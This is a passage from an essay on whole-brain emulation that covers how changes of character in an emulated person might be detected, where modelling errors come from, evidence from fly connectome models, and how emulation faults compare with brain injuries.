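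A correlation of 0.37 leaves room for large changes in people who are still the same. If scores are equally spread out in both sessions, the standard deviation of the change is:

√(2 × (1 − 0.37)) ≈ 1.12 times the standard deviation of the scores

If scores are normally distributed, about 37% of unaltered people would shift by more than one standard deviation. A tester who treated a shift that large as a warning would raise a false alarm for more than a third of faithful emulations.

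Standard tests miss changes of character partly because people learn how to do well on them. According to *Cognitive chicken or the emotional egg*, practice still affects results years later, because players can't unlearn which decks are bad. An emulation that remembered the original's first game would start with the same advantage. Lin, Song and colleagues (2013) note in *Reexamining the Validity and Reliability of the Clinical Version* that some researchers have found that players' personality and emotional state also affect their choices.

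Sullivan-Toole and colleagues got much better figures, 0.64–0.82, from a model that splits each person's play into five parts, such as how fast they learn from losses and how long they remember their own choices. But the model analyses both sessions together and pulls each person's two estimates towards each other. This is sensible if the same person plays both times, but it would be a mistake with an emulation, because the tester is trying to find out whether it is the same person.

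### Reading faces and asking relatives

Tests of social cognition, the ability to understand other people, seem closer to character. In a faux pas test, the examiner reads short stories aloud, and the patient says whether anyone in them said something awkward, and why. For example, a guest might call a lamp ugly without knowing that the host's sister made it. In tests of emotion recognition, the patient names the feelings shown in photographs of faces.

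The results are only loosely related to everyday conduct. Among Spikman's patients with head injuries, the ability to recognise sad faces was only a modest guide to the behavioural problems that relatives and friends described. A loose link makes sense because someone can fail to see that a friend is sad and still be kind whenever the friend says so, while a confidence trickster may read faces extremely well. Many people with bvFTD still know the rules, so a test that only requires them to recognise wrongdoing may miss their loss of concern.

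Relatives see what the patient does at home, and doctors depend heavily on their accounts to diagnose possible bvFTD. In the studies that Urso and colleagues pooled, nearly everyone with the disease received this diagnosis, but so did about four in ten people without it.

These false alarms may make relatives look worse at noticing change than they are. Many of the people wrongly included had some other illness and may really have behaved differently from before. A neurologist needs to know which disease caused the change, but the builders of an emulation would first want to know whether its behavior had changed at all, and a relative's report could be quite good evidence of that. It would still be far from exact, since even the healthy people in Rankin's study often disagreed with their relatives.

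### The frontal lobe paradox in law

Courts and social services already have to assess people who sound more capable than their actions show. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. According to The Conversation's *Frontal lobe paradox*, social workers and care managers usually decide whether someone has the capacity to refuse care.

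Assessors mostly judge whether someone can live alone by talking to them. A woman with a frontal injury might explain sensibly that she would cook every day, take her tablets and call her brother if anything went wrong. The assessor concludes that she can manage alone, but she goes home and does none of it. The interview tested whether she understood her situation, but gave little evidence of whether she could act on that understanding when hungry and tired. Psychologists call this the frontal lobe paradox. It can leave people without help they badly need, but assessors who suspect it too readily could also override competent people who merely make unwise choices.

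According to the British Psychological Society's *Representatives of the Division of Neuropsychology*, psychologists want these assessments changed so that assessors consider how well the person copes with important everyday tasks, using reports from occupational therapists and the views of people who know the person well. 3PB's *Jim Hirschmann highlights the Court of Protection Bar Association’s work in co-ordinating* (2026), a notice from a group of barristers, announces a practical guide to the paradox for lawyers whose clients may be affected.

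There is surprisingly little research behind all this. In *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022) screened 20,537 search results and found only 28 relevant documents. Seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000. Much of the recent publicity traced back to one opinion article from 2018, and opinion articles tended to cite one another. Newstead and colleagues don't doubt that the problem exists, but they worry that people will mistake opinion for evidence when they change the law.

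However, the review's list of 28 is incomplete because its search missed the Iowa shopping study, which compared groups of patients and found this kind of discrepancy. The paradox is therefore somewhat better supported than the review suggests, although observing nine patients in a mall can't show how many people in capacity assessments are affected.

### A test battery for emulations

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) offers the most developed proposal for testing an emulation against its original. Linssen and Koene both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which is devoted to moving minds to other substrates. They point out that builders will have to make many compromises between accuracy and the amount of computation required, such as how many compartments to divide each neuron into or how finely to divide time. To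 choose sensibly, builders need to know how each compromise affects the finished copy.

In one set of tests, the builders would compare how often neurons in the simulated network fire, how their firing is correlated, and how the network responds to stimulation. These tests can expose technical faults. For example, if the simulation's time steps are too long, its neurons start to fire in synchrony, and the problem fades as the steps get shorter. But nobody can yet interpret most neural activity, so the builders could not tell from a difference in firing patterns whether the copy had become less patient.

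The other tests would examine the emulated person. Linssen and Koene stress that the aim is a matching profile, not a high score. If the original had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. The same principle would apply to character, so testers should worry if a bad-tempered man's emulation were good-tempered.

Most of their examples, though, measure cognition or physical skill. They include mazes, mental rotation, peg boards, vocabulary, several memory tasks, and the Wisconsin test, which EVR passed easily. One example, a questionnaire about how people regulate their behaviour, is closer to everyday life. Social cognition, helpful behaviour and the understanding of other people's minds are covered in a single sentence, with no test named. Mystical experience is covered at greater length, with two named questionnaires.

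This list is illustrative. Linssen and Koene say that there is no standard battery and that testers should keep adding to the list. They also want each test checked for reliability and for whether it predicts what people do in real life. Many tests in this literature would have difficulty meeting the second requirement. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity.

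Changes of character are especially hard to judge in an emulation, because someone who wakes up without a biological body may reasonably change their needs, desires and goals. A woman who used to worry about her health might stop, and might then take more risks. If her emulation became reckless, the builders could not easily tell whether she was responding to her new situation or their model was wrong, and they might be tempted to choose the first explanation every time.

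Comparing several emulations would not settle the cause. If all of them became more reckless, the cause could be the shared experience of uploading, but it could equally be a mistake the builders made in every model. Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload, before the new life has had much effect. This should help with faults that act at once, but it would miss a fault in how synapses change over months, and relatives would not yet have seen much of the emulation.

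### What to add, and what would still get through

The clinical record suggests adding a before-and-after comparison by people who know the original well. Several relatives and colleagues could rate the person's character before the scan, then rate the emulation after living or working with it for some months. The Iowa scales also include ratings of character before an injury, but raters have to make those from memory. To test how observant the raters were, the builders could include a version with a deliberate fault, if they thought it ethical to create one. Even observant relatives can miss behaviour that is hidden from them, such as the schoolteacher with the orbitofrontal tumour collecting pornography in secret. A wife may also be too relieved to have her husband back to look closely for faults.

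A test that made people give up something they value would be harder to pass just by knowing the right answer. Crockett's volunteers had to give up money to spare a stranger electric shocks, so their choices showed how much they would give up. The original could make the same kind of choices before the scan, for comparison with the emulation's. But someone who had grown cold towards his own family might still give up as much money to spare a stranger pain in a laboratory, and one session can be a poor guide to a person's usual behaviour, as the gambling task shows.

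Builders could also send the emulation on errands. Tranel and colleagues proposed a virtual version of the shopping test to save time, and this would suit an emulation with a simulated body. The testers could make it longer and less structured, and add small temptations, such as a shop assistant who gives too much change. This might detect a change like EVR's. It might miss the change in someone who was still honest and well organised but had lost all affection for other people, and an emulation that suspected a test might behave better than usual.

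Faux pas and emotion tests are easy enough to include, mainly to check whether the emulation still understands people, but they would not show whether it cares about them.

Some changes would show only over a long period of ordinary life. EVR lost his savings, jobs and marriages gradually. An emulation watched for several years would have time to face disappointment, boredom and easy opportunities to cheat, but a faithful one would also have time to change for ordinary reasons, as the original might have.

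## What errors would an emulation contain, and would they average out?

An emulation would almost certainly contain errors, because every stage of building one involves some guesswork. Their effect on character would depend partly on whether they were random or systematic. Random errors vary independently from part to part, so they partly cancel when a neuron adds up its inputs, whereas a systematic error doesn't cancel because it shifts all parts of the same type in the same direction.

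### Where the errors would come from

The software that reads the scan could miss synapses or report ones that don't exist. Linssen and Koene reason that synapses store memories, so they expect missed synapses to erase or distort a person's memories, much like retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. But synapses also carry the signals behind self-control and affection, so it isn't obvious that only memory would suffer.

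Missed synapses can be concentrated in one type of cell. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a model from a recent connectome of a female fly. In that connectome, Kenyon cells, which help flies learn about smells, average about 37 outgoing connections each, compared with about 200 in an earlier connectome of another fly. Two healthy flies are unlikely to differ that much, so the software used for the newer connectome probably missed most of these synapses.

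*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) compared several maps of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Two maps of the same fly, made with different synapse-detection software, differed about 80% as much as the maps of the two most similar flies. This is worrying for anyone who wants to copy an individual, although the result comes from one small circuit and one of the detectors is fairly old.

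Mineault points out that even a perfect connectome shows only how many synapses join two neurons, not how much current each synapse passes or how long the signal takes. The software could also misclassify neurons by type, or by whether they excite or inhibit their targets. Because the software predicted the wrong neurotransmitter, two large neurons in Minnick's model excite the Kenyon cells, which they inhibit in real flies.

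Electron microscopes reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that help determine how easily each neuron fires. A wiring map may also leave out electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from one neuron to another. In Minnick's model, the giant fibre neuron, which triggers a fly's escape take-off, could not activate its motor neuron until the team added a stand-in for the missing electrical synapse by hand.

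Some signals between neurons don't use synapses. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues measured how activity spreads between neurons in living worms. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites their results as evidence that wiring alone predicts this spread poorly, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. The paper's own fly model predicted that a cell type called Usnea was unimportant for feeding, but real flies extend the proboscis to sugar less often when experimenters silence Usnea. Blocking a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, a class of chemical messenger, had the same effect, so Usnea probably relies on signals that the model lacks.

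Builders would introduce further errors by simplifying the neurons. A detailed model divides one neuron into thousands of compartments, each with its own voltage. Linssen and Koene report that accuracy declines gradually as modellers merge compartments, and that there is no established rule for how many are enough. The fly models mostly represent each neuron as a single point.

Running the model adds numerical errors. Long time steps can cause artificial synchrony, and limited numerical precision can distort connection strengths. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a fly model on a chip that stored these strengths as whole numbers from −256 to 255. The team had to weaken 1,091 connections that exceeded the limits. These connections were only 0.007% of the total, but they were the strongest in the model, and every error was in the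 same direction.

Finally, the emulation has to start in some state, with particular neurons firing and particular chemicals present, and a scan of a dead brain can't fully record that state.

Many of these errors would be systematic, because builders cannot measure every neuron separately and have to reuse settings. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections with only 734 adjustable settings. A mistake in one setting could therefore shift thousands of connections together.

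### What averaging can and can't do

Suppose that a neuron has 10,000 inputs of equal strength, and that the model gets each one wrong by a typical 20%, as often too strong as too weak. Adding up the inputs makes the total 10,000 times as large as one input. The typical error in the total is only √10,000, or 100, times as large as the error in one input, because the errors partly cancel. The relative error in the sum is therefore:

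20% ÷ √10,000 = 0.2%

If every input is instead 5% too strong, the sum is also 5% too strong. The error in the sum is then 25 times as large as before, even though the error in each input is a quarter as large.

This calculation assumes that the inputs are equal, that their errors are independent and average zero, and that the neuron simply adds them up. Small departures from independence matter a great deal. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.01 with one another, the error in the sum becomes:

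20% × √(1/10,000 + 0.01) ≈ 2%

That is ten times as large as before. Unequal inputs also weaken the averaging. If one input supplies a tenth of the total, a 20% error in that input alone shifts the sum by 2%.

Many neurons receive excitation and inhibition that nearly balance, and then a modest error in one of them can have a large effect. In this example, the net drive is excitation minus inhibition:

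| Error | Excitation | Inhibition | Net drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Excitation 5% too strong | 105 | 95 | 10 |
| Inhibition 5% too strong | 100 | 99.75 | 0.25 |
| Both 5% too strong | 105 | 99.75 | 5.25 |

If a neuron receives 100 units of excitation and 95 of inhibition, its net drive is 5. An emulation that sets the excitation 5% too high doubles the net drive, while one that sets the inhibition 5% too high nearly eliminates it. If both are 5% too high, the net drive is also only 5% too high. Random errors also matter more when excitation and inhibition nearly cancel. If each comes from 10,000 equally strong inputs with independent 20% errors, the typical error in the net drive is about 0.28, or 5.5% of its correct value.

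The numbers are invented, and the example treats excitation and inhibition as fixed. In a real circuit, extra excitation usually recruits extra inhibition, which would partly restore the net drive. An emulation that reproduced this feedback accurately would be less sensitive than the table suggests, but its builders would also have to get the strength of the feedback right.

### Do tiny disturbances spread?

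Averaging would help little if the brain amplified the remaining error. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, electrically stimulated single neurons in the touch area of rats' brains. On average, this caused the animal to respond in 5% of trials. Stimulating excitatory neurons had a weak effect, while stimulating inhibitory neurons had a stronger but more variable one.

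Other neurons seem to have less influence. When Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single cells in the thalamus, the animals responded no more often than without stimulation. The effect also varies between neurons within the touch cortex. In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) linked an excitatory neuron's influence to how strongly it normally responds when something moves the whiskers.

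*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) reports that even one extra spike, or electrical pulse, in a single neuron of a rat's cortex led to about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. An emulation with one misplaced spike would therefore soon have a different pattern of activity from the original brain.

But two patterns of activity can differ while the person's character stays the same. Two weather forecasts that start with slightly different temperatures may predict completely different wet days next month, yet both can describe a place with mild winters and dry summers. Similarly, a patient woman and her emulation might answer the same rude letter on different days and in different words, but both would probably answer politely.

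London and colleagues argue that if the cortex amplifies tiny disturbances, the exact timing of each spike must be very noisy, so the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* uses a computer model that illustrates how this could work. Adding a little noise to the model moved the spikes noticeably but barely changed how accurately a stimulus could be read from the network's activity. With 30 times as much noise, the spikes looked quite different, but the accuracy fell only modestly.

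The same may not be true everywhere in the brain. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice as they touched objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes fell within brief periods just after a touch, and their number often varied as little as theoretically possible. An emulation might need accurate timing in circuits like this one. But fine touch has little to do with character, and it is unclear how precise timing must be in the regions that matter most to character.

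Stability might also depend on wiring details that an average error rate would miss. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* proposes that a network can respond to a single cell without runaway activity if neurons with many inputs tend to have few outputs. An emulation could have the right average number of connections and still lose that pattern.

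Diverging activity could also affect character indirectly, because a different decision can lead to different experiences, and people learn from experience. After ten years, an emulation and its original might have grown apart, as identical twins do, even if the copying had no faults.

### What fly models can tolerate

Shiu and colleagues deliberately put errors into their fly model to see whether its predictions would survive. They used the 164 predictions that they could compare with experiments:

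| Change to the model | Predictions that stayed the same | Predictions that matched experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91% |
| All connections 30% weaker | 90% | 85% |
| All connections 30% stronger | 95% | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% weaker | 95% | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% stronger | 96% | 89% |

This impressive tolerance for systematic errors seems to contradict the example of balanced excitation and inhibition. However, the neurons in this model are silent until stimulated, so they have no constant balance that a small error could upset. The team also adjusted the strength of the sensory input to compensate when they changed all the connections. And many of the predictions were only that a neuron would *not* make the fly extend its proboscis, which a rather inactive model would often get right.

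Errors in the pattern of connections disrupted the model much more. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated the main feeding neuron in only one of 100 runs, compared with every run of the correct model. The model normally treats the transmitter glutamate as inhibitory, but in flies it can also be excitatory. When the team made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, so this fly would have swallowed things that a real fly refuses. Many other predictions survived, so a brief test might have missed the fault.

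Yad and Nabila found a circuit that could tolerate almost no error. They trained models of the fly's compass to remember a direction after the cue had disappeared, which the models did to within about a degree. Strengthening or weakening all the connections by 1% raised the error to 10–28 degrees.

A memory of this kind depends on neurons that keep one another active, so small errors build up over time. Imagine a loop of neurons that passes on exactly 100% of its activity at each step. The activity stays constant. If the loop passes on only 99%, then after 40 steps the remaining activity is:

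0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

A third of the signal is gone. At 101%, the activity would have grown by about half. Yad and Nabila attribute the compass models' fragility to the same need for fine tuning, although those models are more complicated.

Real brains are probably sturdier than these models. A fly's internal compass drifts gradually in the dark and visual cues correct it, so it doesn't seem to depend on perfect tuning. When Yad and Nabila added noise during training, the models became less sensitive to errors but were less accurate even without them. This suggests that an emulation tuned only for accuracy could be more fragile than the brain it copies. Nobody knows whether patience or a lasting mood depends on circuits that need such fine tuning.

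Recalibrating the model can repair some errors. Yad and Nabila moved noise-trained models to a version of the same fly's connectome that differed only in how it filtered out weak connections. The typical error was 45 degrees, but adjusting about 30 settings, one for each cell type, reduced it to 8. When the synapse detector changed, the same adjustment reduced the error only from 83 to 61 degrees, where 90 would be guesswork. The missing information was in the pattern of connections, so adjusting the overall strength of each cell type could not restore it.

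Minnick's model is the most interesting comparison for character, because one error left its ordinary behaviour almost intact but changed how it learned. The model controlled a simulated fly that had to find sources of smell behind walls. With the measured wiring, it reached 95% of them. With randomly rewired connections, it reached 18%, although each neuron kept the same number of connections. (The researchers wrote the rule for turning towards a smell themselves. The brain model determined how strongly the fly was attracted.)

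The same model had a large fault in its sense of smell because it made one class of synapse far too strong. A smell activated 68% of its Kenyon cells, compared with 5–10% in real flies, and the cells kept firing when there was no smell. When the simulated flies received a punishment signal without any smell, they learned to avoid the smell anyway. After the researchers reduced those synapses to 15% of their original strength, the flies learned to avoid the smell only if punishment had come with it.

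A builder who tested only whether the original fly could find its way around would have missed this fault. An emulated person with a similar fault might seem normal at first but learn the wrong lessons from experience. He might become wary of a friend just because someone mentioned that friend on a bad day, and he might gradually come to think worse of other people.

The same model still worked fairly well after scattered losses. When Minnick's team removed 20% of the neurons at random, the fly still reached an average of 2.5 out of three sources. It reached none when they removed the 1% of neurons with the most synapses, but its legs had almost stopped moving, so this result is weak evidence about the fly's preferences.

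Correcting one error can expose another. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) describes a fly model in which the researcher changed 44 neurons in the smell pathway from excitatory to inhibitory. This reduced the overlap between the responses to different smells, but it left only 0.7% of the Kenyon cells active, too few to tell the smells apart, so the researcher multiplied the strength of those cells' inputs by eight. The model also ignores every connection with fewer than five synapses. It reproduced only eight of 13 benchmark results from Shiu's model, perhaps because of the ignored connections, the change to the 44 neurons, or both.

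### Different settings, same performance

The builders of an emulation might get many individual settings wrong and still end up with circuits that work. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the digestive system of crabs and lobsters. They varied the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the neurons, and found that very different combinations could produce almost the same rhythm, an example of degeneracy.

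However, models that perform equally well can work differently inside. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models of the fly's visual system to detect motion, all with the same wiring but with different starting values for the unknown settings. In real flies, neurons called T4c respond to upward movement. The models fell into three groups:

| What T4c responded to | Average error in detecting motion |
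|---|---|
| Upward movement, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Downward movement | 5.316 |
| No particular direction | 5.357 |

The models in the second group had these neurons the wrong way round, yet their error was less than half a percent higher. The reversal added so little error because the team had trained a separate network to read each model's output, and it could learn to interpret a reversed signal. In an emulation, the rest of the brain might not adapt in this way. Even so, the example shows how builders who adjusted unknown settings until the copy performed well could settle on the wrong ones.

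A worm model had a similar problem. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) describes a variant whose body movements matched real worms about as well as the standard version's did. But the variant crawled slowly, and it went forward whether it was touched on the head or the tail, while a real worm backs away from a touch on the head. Tuning the model's connections to improve forward crawling did not necessarily improve other behaviour. An emulation tuned to pass one set of tests could likewise respond wrongly in situations the tests left out.

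More data would narrow the possibilities. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied when a model with the correct wiring also has the correct activity. According to the abstract of a talk listed on the seminar website World Wide (2024), wiring alone often doesn't determine activity, but wiring plus recordings from a small subset of neurons can. Lappalainen's models support this, since knowing which direction T4c prefers was enough to pick out those in which two of its input neurons also behaved correctly.

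Recordings from a resting brain might not rule out the wrong solutions. Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings often aren't enough to determine a model's settings, and call for experiments that disturb particular neurons and measure the response. Realistic anatomy also helps. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues found that models of mouse cortex with more biological constraints made better predictions about new conditions. For a person, the most useful recordings would come from moments of temptation, anger or sympathy, because a model could match the brain at rest and still get these wrong.

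### Does the starting state matter?

Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool a patient to around 20 °C and stop the blood circulation for a short time. The brain's electrical activity, measured from the scalp, can disappear. Patients who avoid complications generally wake up with their memories and seem to be the same people. So an emulation probably doesn't need the exact pattern of firing the original brain had at the last moment.

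This comparison has limits. Some patients have strokes or lasting problems with memory and attention, and follow-up studies tend to measure these problems more carefully than changes in character. Cooling also stops the firing but leaves receptors in place, and the levels of many chemicals change slowly in the cold, so a warmed brain restarts from nearly the right chemical state. If an emulation's builders had guessed the amounts of dopamine or stress hormones, it might start from a state the original brain had never been in.

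Whether that mattered would depend on whether the emulation drifted back to normal. Minnick's fly model didn't always do so. Before the team weakened the overactive synapses, its Kenyon cells stayed silent if the model started from silence, but a brief, weak input left two thirds of them firing after it stopped. The same wiring had two stable states, and only the model's history determined which one it was in. After the team weakened the synapses, activity returned to a low level whenever the input stopped.

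Something similar may have happened to the Parkinson's patient who remained manic for weeks after doctors turned off his brain stimulation. Builders could check for this by starting several copies of the same emulation in slightly different chemical states. If all the copies settled into the same mood and habits within a few days, the starting state would matter little. If one stayed cheerful and another stayed suspicious, the builders would need to find out which state was closer to the original person's.

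## How do emulation errors differ from brain injuries?

A stroke kills neurons, whereas most errors in an emulation would leave its neurons running with the wrong settings or connections. Patients' brains also swell, have seizures and partly repair themselves, and an emulation need not do any of this. Some of these differences would lead us to overestimate the risk to an emulation's character from clinical evidence, and others would lead us to underestimate it.

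### Dead cells and faulty cells

A dead neuron sends no signals, but a faulty one can disturb every neuron it connects to. KM, the violent patient whose temper improved after Penfield removed scarred brain tissue, was probably better off without that tissue than with it malfunctioning.

A fault in one kind of cell can severely disrupt behaviour. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) injected zebra finches with a virus in a brain region that helps to produce song. The virus made some of the region's inhibitory neurons produce a toxin that stopped them from passing on signals. With less inhibition, the remaining neurons produced seizure-like bursts of activity, and within ten days the birds' songs were unrecognisable. A stroke kills excitatory and inhibitory neurons alike, so it is a poor guide to this kind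 of imbalance and probably understates the risk. Milder imbalances are more worrying, though, because an emulation as badly disturbed as these finches would be easy to spot.

Builders may also know least about the settings that most affect an emulation's behavior. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that models of a small rhythmic circuit tolerate errors in synapse strength better than errors in the neurons' own electrical properties. Those properties depend on ion channels, which electron microscopes reveal little about. However, this finding may not extend to personality, which is far more complex than a simple rhythm.

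In another respect, lesions overstate the risk. A tumour or a surgeon's knife often damages fibres that only pass through an area. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe how this misled researchers studying the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys. After researchers removed the region by suction, monkeys reacted abnormally to frightening things and had trouble learning that a reward had moved to a different object. Rudebeck and colleagues instead injected a toxin that kills neurons but spares passing fibres, and neither problem appeared. When they removed only a small part of the region, chosen to cut the fibres, both problems appeared.

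One deficit appeared whether or not the fibres survived. Like people with ventromedial damage, the monkeys kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. So an emulation with faulty orbitofrontal neurons but correct fibres might have trouble updating what things are worth to it, yet change less than a human patient would. If the software had traced the long fibres wrongly, human patients would be a better guide to how the emulation would change.

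### One place or the whole brain

A stroke or tumour mostly damages one place, but an emulation could have small errors everywhere. Independent errors partly cancel, so the lesion evidence overstates the risk from them. An error in how the emulation models one type of neuron would affect both hemispheres. Most strokes affect only one, so the evidence from strokes understates the risk from this kind of error.

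Some parts of the brain also rarely appear in the clinical evidence. Strokes follow the arteries, as Bell and Bultitude point out, so they often hit areas that depend on the middle cerebral artery and seldom hit areas with more than one blood supply. Software errors would not follow the arteries, so an error might fall mainly in an area that strokes usually spare. There would then be few patients to compare it with, but that would not show that the error was harmless.

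### The effects of illness

Injury to one part of the brain can lead to damage elsewhere. Swelling presses on healthy tissue, scars can set off seizures, and distant neurons may die after losing the cells they were connected to. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) destroyed the primary visual cortex on one side in seven mice and found far fewer neurons than normal in the visual part of the thalamus on that side. Some of a patient's symptoms may come from losses like these.

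A simulated neuron doesn't die when its neighbours stop working, unless the builders add a rule that makes it. A wrong setting also doesn't spread through the brain over the years the way frontotemporal dementia does. Clinical evidence therefore leads us to overestimate the risk from emulation errors, especially when it comes from patients in the later stages of a disease.

Software could still deteriorate. Linssen and Koene warn that running a person for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage the model. They don't explain how, but a slightly wrong learning rule could cause such damage, because its effects would build up with experience.

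### Recovery

Doctors usually study patients days to years after an injury, when the brain has had time to adapt. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* reports that deficits are often worst soon after a brain area stops working. An emulation that could not adapt might stay in that early state, in which case the clinical evidence would understate the effect of its faults.

Mice in another of Quintana's experiments quickly adapted to having their visual cortex suppressed, but only when the suppression lasted whole sessions. The researchers trained 13 mice to detect faint patterns and used light to suppress the visual cortex on a third of the trials. The mice did badly on those trials, even after several days. The researchers then left the light on for whole sessions of about an hour. By the first full day of this, the mice had regained much of their ability, apparently by relying on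 other parts of the brain. When the researchers went back to using the light only occasionally, the mice did badly again.

The mice coped with a constant fault but not with an occasional one. Many faults of character also show only occasionally. A man who can't control his temper may go for weeks without being provoked, which would give his brain little practice at working around the problem. An emulation would have the same difficulty, and it couldn't adapt at all unless its builders had got its learning rules right.

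Recovery might also restore ability but leave character altered. Torok's finches sang almost exactly as before after about 70 days, although activity in the song region was still abnormal. A finch can hear when its song is wrong, which may have helped the birds correct it. A person who can't find a word also notices at once. But someone who has stopped caring about a friend may not notice any mistake, so there may be nothing to drive a repair. If that is right, an emulation that began with faults in both ability and character might gradually lose only the faults in ability, though no experiment has tested this.

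### Which patients reach the journals

Doctors tend to write up patients who surprise them. Suppose 1,000 people have small frontal lesions and 100 of them change in character. If doctors publish reports on 10% of the people who changed and 1% of those who didn't, there will be 10 reports of a change and 9 of no change. More than half of the patients in these reports will have changed, compared with a tenth of all the patients.

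Nobody knows the real publication rates, but published cases fairly clearly overstate how often brain injuries change personality. The same bias probably affects group studies, since the estimated rate of personality change after a head injury fell sharply when reviewers corrected for unpublished studies. Many lesions that seem harmless, such as silent infarcts, never reach a doctor.

The literature may also exaggerate how cleanly brain injury separates character from ability. A patient who ruins his life but still has an IQ of 120 makes a more interesting case report than one who also loses the ability to add. Bell and Bultitude note that some of the most influential cases in neuropsychology became so because the lesions were unusually confined or in rare places. Such lesions are useful for working out what a region does, but they are not typical.

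Other cases, perhaps many, are missing because the change was too slight for anyone to report. Published cases therefore probably overstate how often lesions cause dramatic changes, but they are still good evidence that such changes can happen.

### Which emulations survive testing

Builders would also select among emulations, which could hide changes of character. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen expects them to fill in missing details by seeing what works. If they judge this by tests of ability, the remaining faults will be ones those tests miss.

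Suppose that a team builds 100 versions of one person. These numbers are invented:

| | Character faithful | Character altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the ability tests | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Fails the ability tests | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| All versions | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Testing ability here reduces the share of versions with altered character from 50% to 33%, because badly built versions tend to have faults in both ability and character. If the two kinds of fault were unrelated, the tests would not change the share.

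But the tests also affect which altered versions builders see. Only 10 of the 50 altered versions (20%) kept their abilities, and those are the 10 that pass. A neurologist who examined every version would conclude that character seldom changes without a loss of ability, while the builders, who keep only the versions that pass, would see character change only where abilities were intact. Character change without a loss of ability could therefore be rare in patients but usual among the altered emulations that builders release.

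Repeated adjustment could make this worse. Suppose that each round of tuning has a 2% chance of altering character in a way that the ability tests don't detect. After 20 rounds, the chance that at least one has done so is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Tuning might also correct some earlier changes of character, so this simple calculation could be too pessimistic. Lappalainen and colleagues provide some evidence that choosing models by performance can make them more accurate internally. They tuned their motion-detecting fly models without recordings from neurons, yet the ten best models together correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. Models with random settings did nearly as well at this, but poorly at predicting which direction of movement a neuron prefers, so tuning helped with the neurons' role in the task. It is much less clear that tuning an emulation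 to solve puzzles would also correct the settings behind its kindness.

Selection would work better if the tests included difficult conditions. Crustaceans' rhythmic circuits can have different settings and still behave alike in normal conditions, but *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* reports that at extreme temperatures the rhythm breaks down differently in each animal. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* makes a similar point about single neurons, which can behave alike until outside conditions change. An emulation that is pleasant in a quiet office might likewise reveal its faults only when frightened, humiliated or short of money.

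Builders might also accidentally select for the wrong character. A version that never complains is easier to work with than a stubborn one, even if the stubborn one is closer to the original. After many rounds of selection, the team might have an emulation that everybody liked but that was far too obedient to be the person they had scanned.

### What builders can do and doctors can't

Builders could rerun an emulation from exactly the same starting point, which no doctor can do with a patient. They could do this even if the model includes random noise, because a program can store the random numbers it used and repeat them.

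Comparing two *different* versions is harder, because even a harmless change of setting would soon make their thoughts diverge. The builders would need to run each version many times with different noise. Suppose one version loses its temper in 12 of 100 runs of the same argument, and a version with slightly weaker inhibition does so in 31. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, so the setting evidently affects temper. But Benson-Tilsen expects experiments on a complete emulation to be extremely expensive, so a team might not be able to afford hundreds of runs.

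Builders could also read every variable in the model, so they could trace an outburst back to the neurons that set it off. They would still have to know what those neurons should have done. By contrast, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and single-neuron recordings in people come only from very small areas, in clinical settings.

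The greatest practical advantage of emulation is that some errors can be reversed. Linssen and Koene expect companies to offer regular back-ups of emulated people. A back-up can undo a fault that develops while the emulation is running, but not one in the original scan or the neuron model, because even the earliest back-up contains it. Restoring a back-up would also erase everything the person had experienced since it was made, so they might reasonably refuse. And if the emulation had spent months adapting to a wrong setting, correcting it might disrupt the emulation again.

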